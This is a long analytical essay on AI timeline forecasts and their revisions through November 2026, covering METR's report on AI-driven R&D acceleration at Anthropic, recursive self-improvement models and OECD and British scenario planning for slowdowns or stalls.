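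Kokotajlo credited the August revision to a conversation with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, though its timing, in the weeks of disappointment over GPT-5, makes it look like a reaction to claims of a wall. Greenblatt was arguing at the time that progress in 2025 had been somewhat faster than before, but without the big jumps that larger training runs might have brought. The two men had therefore stopped expecting an acceleration, which is different from expecting a plateau. Lifland's "downlift" presumably refers to METR's finding that AI had slowed experienced programmers by 19%, which is about how useful the tools were. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the previous model had. A large part of the difference came from assuming that AI would do less to speed up research before coding was fully automated.

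The claims of a wall and the later dates coincided, but by the forecasters' own account the claims did little to cause the later dates. Stated reasons can be incomplete, as Kokotajlo acknowledges in his remark about his intuitions. The mood in the field shifted the same way. According to Wiblin (2026), the first reasoning models brought a wave of short timelines in early 2025, but by the end of the year people's dates were later than before those models appeared. He asked whether the cause was mood, confusion or a series of surprising research results. Whatever the cause, the published benchmark trends had not slowed.

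Newspapers made the change look larger than it was. The AI Futures Project complains that the *Guardian*, the *Independent* and others compared the most likely year in the old forecast with the new model's output, and that some mistook Lifland's settings for Kokotajlo's view. It concedes that it had not displayed its old medians prominently.

### Back toward earlier dates

In April 2026 the group's main forecast was for an "automated coder", an AI so good that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Kokotajlo moved his median for this from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. They had concluded from METR's new task suite and results for newer models that horizons were doubling every 4 to 4.5 months, rather than every 5.5. Claude Opus 4.6 had also impressed Kokotajlo so much that he cut his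 estimate of the horizon an automated coder would need, at 80% reliability, from three years of work to one.

In a rough calculation, ten doublings at 5.5 months each would have taken 55 months. Cutting the requirement to a third removes 1.6 doublings, and the other 8.4 take about 34 months at the faster pace. That brings the date 21 months closer, while Kokotajlo actually moved his by about a year and a half. His full model is more complicated, but a forecast this sensitive to the doubling time will change whenever METR revises its data.

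In August the AI Futures Project therefore added two methods that did not rely on time horizons. One extrapolated the revenue of the leading developer. The other used coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. Kokotajlo put uplift at 2, assumed that the part above 1 doubled every five months, and thought an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The part above 1 would then grow from 1 to 19 in 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date around May 2028. All the methods agreed closely, and he became slightly more confident. But the same people chose the inputs for each method, and they acknowledge they may have leaned subconsciously toward numbers that confirmed their views.

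A third author, Brendan Halstead, made an adjustment similar to the mixture in the table of invented numbers. The model put the chance of an automated coder at 70% by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought these figures were overconfident and lowered them to 60% and 80%, which has about the same effect as adding an 11% to 14% chance that something outside the model blocks the milestone through 2034. He did not call this a plateau; his reasons included unknown factors and the chance that AI models' judgment and trustworthiness would limit their usefulness, since these may be harder to improve than technical skill.

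Revisions of a few months deserve little attention. In the LessWrong comments on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one forecaster first placed himself between Kokotajlo and Lifland, then rechecked his numbers, moved toward slightly later dates and admitted that his views "aren't that stable on reflection". Kokotajlo and Lifland shared a model and most of their evidence but did not converge. A commenter on *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) noted that Kokotajlo's median for AGI was by then less than two and a half years away, yet their gap had not closed. Lifland agreed that this was "somewhat concerning". They were about four years apart at the start of 2026, which was more than any single revision either of them made between January 2025 and August 2026.

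### November 2026

On November 10, five days after METR's report on Anthropic, the group moved its dates again. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. A company with this AI would rather fire its human researchers than have the world's best human team and no AI. They also put the chance of AGI, as they define it, arriving before 2028 at 35% to 65%. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, had given the superhuman researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

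METR had guessed that AI caused some 80% of the rough doubling in Anthropic's pace. The group worked out that AI alone was multiplying the pace by 1.7. Even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given such a figure less than a 4% chance by that month. They then extrapolated in several ways:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Recent pace of progress continues in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
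| Anthropic's shares of automated research tasks keep growing | late 2027 |
| Self-reported productivity gains keep growing exponentially | mid-2028 |
| The group's model, keeping only simulated histories that match 1.7 | February 2027 |

The last method treats METR's estimate as a fact. Suppose that METR would report a speed-up this large 80% of the time if it were real and 10% of the time if it were not. Someone who trusted the old model would give the speed-up a 4% chance of being real before the report and, by Bayes' rule, only a 25% chance after it. To go much higher, a forecaster has to have believed before the report that the model was wrong, or believe that METR is very unlikely to be mistaken or that other evidence points the same way. Lifland and colleagues say that other sources influenced them too, and part of their post discusses why the model failed, without reaching a firm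 answer.

Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), but the company's redactions leave outsiders little to check. One skeptic wrote that the report "is missing too much", and Ajeya Cotra of METR called for far more concrete evidence. Critics have also asked how well METR can check a company whose cooperation it needs. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He worries that some people now expect superintelligence in 2027. He thinks many of them were correcting their failure to react to what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months.

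### Crowds, panels and surveys

Other forecasters give dates decades later, partly because they mean something else by AGI.

Metaculus, a website that combines volunteers' predictions, has two questions about when general AI will arrive. In July 2026 the median forecast was August 2028 for "weakly general AI", a single system that can do a short list of things such as passing a form of the Turing test, and October 2032 for the "first general AI system", which must also be able to assemble a complicated model car. Slow progress in robotics could therefore delay the second date even if language models kept improving. The careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours reported a median of 2031 for the harder question in December 2024, just after the first wave of stories about a wall. Over the next year and a half, the median moved back by about a year and a half. Forecasters on the site don't have to give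 reasons, so nobody can tell how much of this shift came from belief in a plateau.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) defines AGI much more strictly. AGI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, and most of the panel must agree that it exists. The median expert gave this an 80% chance of happening before 2100. Assuming it does happen, the median date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records on other questions.

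This forecast resembles the mixture above, with 20% set aside for AGI not arriving this century. If one person held both views, the date by which they gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving would be the 62.5th percentile of the distribution whose median is 2050, some years later than the 2050 figure people quote. The 20% covers bans, wars and a panel that cannot agree, as well as any belief in a plateau.

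The wording of a question can move a forecast by decades. In the autumn of 2023, AI Impacts, a research project that surveys scientists who publish on machine learning, asked 2,778 of them when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. The combined forecast reached 50% in 2047. For machines that could do every occupation better and more cheaply, it reached 50% only in 2116, 69 years later, though the two questions seem almost equivalent. A year earlier, the dates had been 2060 and 2164. Both moved closer in the year of ChatGPT and GPT-4, when Marcus's essay was already well known. The survey came before the reports about Orion, so it doesn't measure their effect.

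### If computation grows more slowly

A forecaster does not need to believe in a plateau to expect long delays. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that the time horizon depends on effective computation, which is training computation multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. Methods improve through experiments, which also take computation, and new ideas may get harder to find. In their model the efficiency of methods then ends up growing at a fixed multiple of the growth rate of experimental computation. If training and experiments keep their shares of the total, everything on the right-hand side depends on one quantity:

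growth rate of the horizon = c × growth rate of computation

The constant c comes from a period when computation and the horizon both grew at steady rates. If the growth rate of computation halves, a horizon that doubled every seven months will double every fourteen, and going from 16 hours to a working month will take almost four years instead of two.

To test this, Whitfill and colleagues compared small and large models within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, where models differ in size but use nearly the same methods. On logarithmic scales, a single slope accounted for 91% of the variation that remained after allowing for differences between families and benchmarks. The figure rose to 95% once they corrected for models trained on too much or too little text for their size. The trend leveled off somewhat at the top, and they do not regard two families as decisive.

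They then used OpenAI's own spending projections, in which the growth of computation slows from about 2028. A model with a one-month horizon at 50% success would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% success, the delay would be seven years. It is longer because the 80% horizon is shorter, so more of its remaining growth falls in the slow years.

Events since then have weakened the forecast more than the argument. If the horizon was 16 hours in March 2026, the doubling times used earlier put a one-month horizon between spring 2027 and spring 2028, before the slowdown or just as it begins. The recent speed-up also fits poorly with strict proportionality. For horizons to double every four months instead of seven, computation would have had to grow 1.75 times as fast as before. Epoch AI's figures for OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024 and 2025 show no sign of that, so better methods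 must have contributed more than the equation allows, at least for a while.

The equation also leaves out research labor. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that this rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI researchers improve AI without more chips. In an appendix they add labor to the model. If labor keeps growing at its old rate, labor and computation count equally in research, and research adds as much as training computation does, then halving the growth of computation slows the horizon's growth by 37.5% instead of 50%. If AI systems now do a growing share of the research, as METR believes they do at Anthropic, labor might grow much faster than its old rate.

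### The case for long timelines

Much of the case for late dates is that models do better on tests than at real work. Naam says many of the forecasters' predictions have been "stunningly accurate", but he thinks their error comes from the tests, because a computer can only grade tasks with a clear right answer, and those are the tidier part of any job.

How much this delays a forecast depends on whether the gap stays constant. Suppose a model with a 16-hour horizon on benchmarks has a horizon of only 1.6 hours on real research. If both horizons double every four months, the research horizon reaches a month about 13 months after the benchmark horizon does. If the research horizon doubles only every eight months, it takes four and a half years to reach a month, compared with 14 months for the benchmark horizon. Naam reads OpenAI's records as showing that the gap is growing, which would mean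 the longer delay. But those records cover a few months at one company, and they conflict with what METR found at another.

Others expect late dates because they think language models lack something, such as the ability to learn a new skill from a few examples, as people do. If AGI requires that ability, models can keep breaking records on programming tasks without bringing AGI closer, and no trend line can predict its date, because it depends on a discovery that could come at any time. A forecaster who finds this plausible should assign more probability to AGI not arriving on the present path, but not all of that probability should go to "never". Researchers went from the first transformer to ChatGPT in about five years, and a new idea might spread faster with today's computers and funding.

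Both camps can learn from the airspeed record, an example Astral Codex Ten uses. Jets replaced propellers when propellers reached their limit, so anyone who had forecast the record from the limits of propellers would have been wrong. The record then stopped at about 3,500 km/h because no government or company wanted to pay for the next technology. AI progress could also stop for lack of funding, even if the science still worked.

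Later dates should also come with wider ranges. The AI Futures Project told a reader that bad news for AI would tend to make its forecast later and less certain, because the remaining probability would spread over more years, and computation and the research workforce would grow more slowly in those years. Someone who moves a median from 2028 to 2035 after a disappointing release, but is as sure of the new date as of the old one, has probably made a mistake.

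### How earlier forecasts scored

Kokotajlo's reputation rests on *What 2026 Looks Like*, a 2021 blog post that predicted the next five years of AI with unusual accuracy. America restricted chip exports to China and AI beat people at the negotiation game Diplomacy, both years earlier than he predicted, but the flood of AI propaganda he expected did not come.

*AI 2027* is harder to grade. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) concluded that measured progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They averaged predictions within categories first. Using the individual predictions directly would have given a mean of 75% or a median of 84%, but they considered that method worse. By July, with more data, they put the pace at around 75%, and in August they put it at 70% to 90%.

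An overall score can hide the measure that matters most for the dates. Second Thoughts pointed out that AI's contribution to research in February was only 17% of the predicted level, by the authors' own estimate, and that benchmark scores and data-center construction had raised the average. Revenue was at 80% of the prediction and later overtook it. By November, Lifland and colleagues thought that the speed-up from AI was five months ahead of the scenario. Such a large shift in nine months suggests that either the change was extraordinarily fast or one of the estimates was poor. Lifland and colleagues have also lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping when the scenario began. Forecasts of an intelligence explosion depend on this speed-up, and nobody has yet measured it well.

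Forecasters have also underestimated progress. In 2022, Lifland wrote that he and the crowd had "badly underestimated" gains on two benchmarks, MATH and MMLU, and moved his median forecast for AGI from 2060 to 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute said in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is still substantially too pessimistic about progress. By contrast, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that AI would read scans better than radiologists within five years and that hospitals should stop training them, but hospitals still employ radiologists. Amodei predicted in March 2025 that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months, which did not happen across the industry. In these examples, forecasters mostly underestimated gains in test scores and overestimated how quickly jobs and products would change, which supports Naam's point about the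 gap between the two.

Lifland's experience shows how hard it is to learn from a forecast's score. In 2025 the group's model predicted a superhuman coder in December 2028, but he chose 2030 because he distrusted the model. In August 2026 he was glad he had chosen a later date, and he again set his dates later than the model's, though by a smaller margin. Three months later he expected a superhuman researcher, a harder milestone, in 2027. If METR is right, his caution was a mistake.

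Some forecasts can soon be scored. Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027, and Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance of that at around 6%. A common score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. The 6% forecast will score 0.004 if Anthropic's prediction fails and 0.88 if it comes true. The *AI 2027* forecasters put the chance of AGI before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. If AGI hasn't arrived by then, the lowest of their forecasts will score 0.12 and the highest 0.42. These forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development, but Anthropic has already postponed its next training run for safety reasons. The forecasters have not specified how long a delay would have to be before their forecasts no longer count.

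## Whether a slowdown in language models would delay the Singularity

Many people who expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 expect the Singularity soon afterward, while people who believe in a wall tend to dismiss both predictions. The two groups often share the argument that the Singularity requires machines that improve machines, and that language models are the current route to them, so the Singularity would be delayed if language models stalled. Any step of this argument could be wrong, and the conclusion also depends on what exactly has stalled.

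### Vinge's condition for failure

Vinge thought the Singularity required greater-than-human intelligence but could begin without self-improving AI. He thought "intelligence amplification", in which computers make people smarter, was probably a much easier way to reach that intelligence. In 1993 he wrote that someone with a doctorate and a good workstation could probably already get the top score on any written intelligence test. He expected self-improvement to make progress very fast once greater-than-human intelligence existed.

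The economist Noah Smith makes a similar point about current models in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, on his blog Noahpinion. In about three years, AI went from failing at addition to solving problems that no mathematician had been able to solve, and nobody calls this an intelligence explosion. Smith expects AI to become superhuman in most fields within a fairly small number of years if progress continues at its present steady rate. That would meet Vinge's definition of the Singularity without an intelligence explosion. A gradual Singularity might not need the self-improving machines that a sudden one requires.

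Self-improvement was central to Vinge's account of how the Singularity might fail. At a workshop in August 1992, most participants thought that computers would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years. A minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than people believed, which could put the computers of the time ten orders of magnitude behind the brain. If hardware doubled in power every 18 months, even that gap would close in about 50 years, so the gap alone would only delay the Singularity. For the Singularity never to happen, hardware also had to stop improving, and Vinge thought it might, if nobody could automate the design work that further improvement required. He also allowed that the philosophers who deny that machines can have minds might be right.

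Clock speeds stalled in the early 2000s, but chip makers kept raising total performance by running more operations in parallel. It is still unclear whether machines can do the design work, and most of the argument is now about designing models rather than chips.

### How strong the loop has to be

I. J. Good thought that machines able to design better machines would "unquestionably" cause an intelligence explosion. Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026) reports a much weaker claim from a 2025 survey, in which 23 of 25 AI experts said that automating AI research could lead to such an explosion. An older post on CITP, the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, supports the weaker claim by arguing that chess programs get less and less benefit from extra computation, and that designing machines may well be similar.

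Forecasters often reduce the question to one number, r, which is how many times the quality of AI software doubles when the total research ever done on it doubles. Each doubling of quality then takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. If AI does all the research using a fixed stock of chips, and software twice as good does research twice as fast, each doubling takes 2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last.

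| r | Research needed for a doubling, compared with the last one | Time needed, compared with the last one | Time for ten doublings if the first takes six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.7 times | 35% longer | 27 years |
| 1 | 2 times | the same | 5 years |
| 1.3 | 1.7 times | 15% shorter | 2.7 years |

Ten doublings are roughly a thousandfold improvement. At r = 1.3, the formula gives infinite quality after about three and a half years, which only means that some factor the formula leaves out must slow the growth before then.

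The table also shows that diminishing returns alone don't rule out an explosion. At r = 1.3, each doubling takes 1.7 times as much research as the last, but the loop still speeds up because the researchers have become twice as fast. To rule out an explosion, a skeptic has to show that each doubling takes more than twice as much research as the last.

The formula leaves out the time it takes to turn a discovery into a better researcher. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Ord calls this the generation time and shows that growth cannot become infinite unless the generation time rapidly approaches zero. Suppose training and testing a new model always takes at least three months. Progress could still be faster than exponential if each model improved on its predecessor by a larger factor than the previous model did, but it would never become infinite.

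Anthropic promised in November 2026 to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research meant to make later models more capable, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. On a four-month cycle, that adds about 12% to the time between generations. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check whether it keeps the promise, and that Anthropic itself decides which research is exempt as safety work.

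The value of r can also change. In *Fund UberTool?*, part of a 2008 debate about AI, the economist Robin Hanson argued that tools often help improve one another in short bursts, but that these bursts usually run out quickly. He counted no more than three in history that had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches the compatible mathematical result that rising research difficulty can end a period of self-amplification. An intelligence explosion could therefore start and then fade before it produced anything like Vinge's Singularity.

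### Estimates of the loop today

Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimated in September that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Suppose every 1% improvement in AI leads, through better research, to a further improvement of L%. The loop just sustains itself when L is 1, so Naam's estimate puts L between 0.1 and 0.2. (If AI did all the research, L would equal r.) At those values, a 1% improvement grows to 1 + L + L² + … = 1/(1 − L) percent, or between 1.11% and 1.25%. A loop this weak makes progress 11% to 25% faster than it would otherwise be, and any further speed-up has to come from a stronger loop or from more people and chips.

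Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) also concluded in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that the loop could not yet sustain itself, though it seemed to be getting stronger. They call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation. Naam's chart of the loop appears to use their model, so the two conclusions probably aren't independent evidence.

Naam's main reasons, as Smith summarizes them, are that OpenAI's records of its own research show models automating only short chunks of it, that each gain in ability speeds up research by less than the last, and that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more chips and money. Naam also saw no sign that progress was accelerating.

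AI that can do only short chunks of research has a limited effect on its speed, because people still have to do the rest. If AI did 60% of a project instantly and people did the other 40% as before, the project would go two and a half times as fast, and making the AI better at its own part wouldn't speed it up any more. For that, AI would have to take over longer or less tidy tasks, where Naam finds slow progress. Theo Jaffee, whom Smith also cites, adds that OpenAI's models can't yet do even the smaller tasks entirely on their own.

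Naam's claim that nothing was accelerating has held up worst. It was reasonable given the public data, because Epoch AI's index had risen at a steady rate since September 2024. But *Recursive Criticality* points out that a loop can become self-amplifying before any acceleration is visible. Less than six weeks after Naam's essay, METR reported that the pace of progress inside Anthropic had roughly doubled.

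METR's researchers also looked for causes other than AI. In May the writer Benjamin Todd had suggested that Anthropic's Mythos model might be so strong because of an unusually large increase in training computation. He wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that it was "too early to tell" whether an acceleration had begun. METR, which had access to Anthropic's data, was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused the speed-up. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, a hiring spree, a store of new data or a research breakthrough might have started the speed-up but could not explain why it had lasted.

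METR's best guess implies that AI alone multiplied Anthropic's pace by about 1.7. In the simple series above, this requires an L of 0.41, two to four times what Naam estimated. METR's range for the whole speed-up is 1.3 to 3 times. If AI's share of the speed-up is the same across that range as in the best guess, L is between about 0.2 and 0.6. The low end matches Naam's highest estimate. The whole range is well below 1, so METR could be right about the acceleration while Cunningham, who works there, is right that the loop does not sustain itself.

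This calculation assumes that the effects of AI's help have already fed back through the loop. If they haven't, L is larger than these figures suggest. If Anthropic got a one-time gain from adopting better tools, L is smaller. Anthropic probably kept some of the evidence that could distinguish between these cases out of the published report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the company's reason: the details could speed up other AI developers. *Recursive Criticality* lends some support to that worry, because in its model, improvements shared between organizations can make the whole field self-amplifying even when no single developer is.

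### What Anthropic reports about itself

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models for the ratings. A task that Claude leads may still have to wait for a person to choose it, supply the chips or judge the result, so although the index shows Claude doing more of the work, it doesn't measure how much sooner the next model will arrive.

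Employees' own estimates are even less useful. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, employees said in informal Slack polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive on average, twice what they had reported a few months earlier. METR considered these polls very weak evidence. If every employee did 12 times as much useful work but the company's progress only doubled, something other than their labor, such as a shortage of chips for experiments, would have to be limiting progress.

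Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at AI doubling the pace of progress, and the company's statements about it have changed quickly. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that the effect of AI was "not yet" a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version, which METR read, gave a central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In September, Anthropic still reported no sustained doubling.

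On November 10, Anthropic announced in an amended filing for its sale of shares that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing as basing this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what the company had observed from current models. A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain. The announcement is therefore partly a forecast and does not report a measured doubling.

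But a doubling may have come earlier than Anthropic said. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic is about to sell shares, so it benefits from seeming fast, but crossing the threshold also obliges it to take expensive security measures.

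In the speed-up described so far, people still direct the research. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mostly assists them and makes few fully autonomous contributions, though METR saw signs that this would soon change. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects a much larger effect once AI can do research autonomously. In the passages Smith quotes, Patel argues that AI research resembles mathematics, because computers can check the results and models can practice thousands of times. He says that models already work at about ten times human speed and could work around the clock, so each automated researcher would do some 50 times as much work a week as a person.

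Patel's comparison with mathematics is too favorable in one respect. A computer can check a formal proof with little computation, but researchers may have to train a large model to find out whether an idea improves it. If they had fifty times as many ideas, many would wait a long time for chips. Patel could answer that better researchers waste fewer experiments, but that depends on judgment, which was the weak point in METR's November tests.

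Cunningham's group also cautions that AI might improve "narrowly", getting ever better at the benchmarks used in AI research without getting better at most other valuable work. The loop could then run fast without producing Vinge's superhuman intelligence.

### Other routes to better machines

Every estimate above concerns language models or systems built from them. If they stalled, would anything else be ready to replace them?

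Yann LeCun, Ilya Sutskever and several new companies are working on the assumption that scaling up language models won't be enough. According to Transformer, critics of scaling tend to agree that people learn far more than AI models do from far less experience, but they disagree about why. A teenager in Florida needs 50 hours of supervised driving to qualify for a license. Waymo's self-driving system has covered more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions in simulation. If the teenager averages 30 miles an hour, Waymo's system has driven over 130,000 times as far on real roads. Waymo's system is not a language model, so the comparison also suggests that abandoning language models doesn't by itself make a machine learn quickly.

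LeCun's proposal is called JEPA, for Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture. A language model predicts the next token, whereas JEPA compresses what it observes into an abstract summary that leaves out unimportant details, then predicts how that summary will change. LeCun wants to combine such a "world model" with a system that acts and learns from the consequences. The combined system could test actions in the model before taking them, as a person imagines whether a sofa will fit through a door. A robot running Meta's V-JEPA 2 has moved objects it had never seen on command. So far, this kind of planning works only on fairly short, specific tasks, and no company has shown that it can do AI research.

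Scott Alexander argues against relying on this disagreement in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, on Astral Codex Ten. As readers restate his argument in the comments, companies are scaling for now because it works. If it stopped working, they would all turn to research at the same time and would find a better method if one existed.

Some of those readers were not convinced. One replied that companies in a race are surely pursuing every approach already. Others cited the researcher Steven Byrnes, who argues that a system trained to imitate can't later be made to keep learning, because that ability has to be built in from the start. Another reader countered that companies freeze their models after training for practical and commercial reasons, and would work harder on continual learning if scaling faltered. None of them had evidence about how long that work would take. One pointed out that even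 a machine that kept learning would have to learn efficiently. If it needed a hundred times as many examples as a person, an employer would have to demonstrate a task 500 to 1,000 times instead of 5 to 10.

Alexander is right that a stall would send more researchers looking for alternatives. But it might also scare off the investors who fund this research, making money for large experiments scarce. Small experiments would continue, but researchers would still have to show that a method that works on a small model also works on a large one.

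Language models could also help discover the kind of AI that replaces them. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* distinguishes automated research that only speeds up progress within the present kind of AI from research that changes what AI is. In the second case, language models would only have to become good enough at research to discover a better kind of AI. Existing studies measure AI's help with familiar methods, so they provide little evidence of whether it can do this.

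### What would be delayed, and by how much

Smith argues that if an intelligence explosion is possible, a slowdown would delay the Singularity but not prevent it, because AI would eventually reach the necessary level. In his examples, if progress ran at half speed, an explosion due in 2028 would come in 2030, and one due in 2032 would come in 2037. His argument holds only if progress has no ceiling below the necessary level. If each year's gain were half the previous year's, for example, AI might never become good enough to run its own research.

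A plateau in pre-training would probably cause only a short delay at first, because models became useful in AI research during the years when OpenAI's loss was nearly flat. A permanent plateau would eventually slow reinforcement learning too, since how far it can improve a model depends on the base model. There is currently little sign of a permanent plateau. According to Infobae, METR saw no major obstacle in algorithms, computation or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months, though it had changed its mind several times and was not confident.

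A plateau in language models would be a bigger setback, because no amount of reinforcement learning or reasoning would then help. The feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research would stop compounding, but researchers would keep the assistance they already had. If that assistance makes work on unfamiliar designs 1.7 times as fast, a replacement that would have taken ten years to find would take about six. If AI helps only with familiar designs, or if funding collapses, the search could take ten years or much longer. The delay would depend on how far the alternatives had already come, which is very hard to judge from outside. The Singularity would come later than current forecasts suggest, but nobody could derive a new date from the language models' trend lines.

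A plateau in AI as a whole would be the failure Vinge described. No kind of machine would get better at designing machines, however much anyone spent. His other routes to the Singularity, through biology and closer links between people and computers, would remain open. He expected machines to take over ever higher-level jobs as the Singularity approached, finally causing real technological unemployment. Even without a Singularity, companies could still automate whatever existing machines could do, which might take decades.

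## How analysts plan for growth, slowdown and standstill

Governments and companies have to set budgets before anyone knows whether language models will stall. A forecast tied to a date helps them only if it turns out roughly right. In a scenario exercise, analysts describe several futures and ask what to do in each, hoping to find decisions that work in all of them. They often give no probabilities because, according to the British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), more data and calculation cannot remove the uncertainty when people don't know even the range of possible outcomes.

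This is a good reason to distrust precise figures, but anyone who has to spend money still has to judge how likely each scenario is. If four scenarios are presented without probabilities, many readers will give each a one-in-four chance, which nobody intended.

### The OECD's four branches

The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, published the best-known exercise that includes a standstill. Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, used evidence up to October 2025 and interviews with nine experts. To make their four branches concrete, they extended METR's time horizons, at 50% success, to mid-2030:

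| Branch | Assumption | Software | Using a computer | Driving without help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | The horizon doubles once more, then stops | 4 hours | 3 minutes | 3 hours |
| Progress slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer than the last | 2 days | 3 hours | 10 hours |
| Progress continues | Doublings keep their present pace | 24 days | over a month | 1 day |
| Progress accelerates | Each doubling comes 10% faster than the last | over a month | over a month | 1 day |

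These are 24-hour days, so 24 of them equal about three and a half months of full-time work. The branches differ widely for office work but are fairly similar for driving, so a trucking company needs four plans less than an accounting firm does.

In the stalled branch, the best systems of 2030 closely resemble those of 2025. They still invent facts, need detailed instructions and review, and cannot learn a new skill on the job, though companies keep adopting them. Hobbs and colleagues suggest this could happen if larger training runs and more reasoning training stop producing gains, nobody invents anything as important as the transformer, investors withdraw, or governments intervene. They compare the stall with airliners, which became much faster between 1930 and 1960 and then stayed at about 500 knots because drag rises steeply near the speed of sound. They compare a slowdown with the search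 for antibiotics, in which researchers found many from the 1940s to the 1960s and far fewer once they had used up the easy discoveries.

The experts expected an outcome by 2030 somewhere between the slowing and continuing branches. Some also thought a halt was plausible, and some thought superintelligence was. Hobbs and colleagues concluded that the evidence could not rule out any branch. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the same range, but it is hardly independent, because its writers worked with the OECD on the scenarios and its chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, was one of the nine experts.

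Claude Opus 4.5 passed the stalled branch's limit for 2030 about three months before the OECD published the paper, though METR's new task suite accounts for some of the margin. Even if the best time horizon of March 2026 doubled only every seven months, it would reach the slowing branch's two-day horizon in early 2027, more than three years ahead of that branch's schedule.

Progress could still plateau, and Hobbs and colleagues mention that it could continue until 2027 and then stop. But a planner who uses their stalled branch now has to start it from today's models. The accelerating branch needs similar care because it assumes each doubling comes 10% faster than the last, a figure they admit is fairly arbitrary. The same abilities would arrive in 2027 if each doubling came 30% faster, and in 2034 if each came 3% faster.

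### The British scenarios drop the standstill

The Government Office for Science, which advises British ministers, built its first set of scenarios in 2023 with more than 70 experts. They chose five uncertainties, such as how capable and how safe AI would be, and gave each two extreme outcomes, which made 32 combinations. Removing the incoherent ones left 13, and the experts voted for the five they found most varied and informative. According to the office's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report*, the aim was to help policymakers find a course of action that could withstand many different conditions.

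In one of the five scenarios, "AI Disappoints", the models of 2030 are only slightly better than the best of 2023. Reasoning models had already overtaken that scenario by April 2025, when the office published the report.

The June 2026 replacement has no such scenario. It rates capability from 1 to 5, and even a 1 means systems substantially more capable than those of 2026. In "Slow Burn", one of the two scenarios with that rating, progress slows after 2028 because computing power and data on specialized work run short and current designs reach their limits. AI writes nearly all code, but skilled people are still better at strategy, negotiation and open-ended tasks.

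The office offers its scenarios for testing policies under strain, which is a reason to include a standstill even though models were improving fast when it wrote them. The office also argues that companies would find better ways to use existing models even if progress slowed sharply. But a department that counts on better AI to cut its costs by 2030 needs to know what happens to its budget if the models stay as they are.

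Even if models stopped improving, the industry could still change a great deal. In the "Plateau" scenario of the Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures*, a shortage of data limits progress and American investment stalls. By 2027 attention shifts to smaller, cheaper models that run locally, and Europe benefits. Buyers of AI might do well in that future even though the developers would not.

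### If the money runs out

In The Guardian's *‘We could hit a wall’* (2026), Bengio called a stall in AI progress "a minority scenario" and said that AI would more likely keep advancing. But he saw "a clear possibility" of an unforeseen difficulty that nobody solves quickly. He thought this could cause a real financial crash, because many of the people investing trillions expect steady progress.

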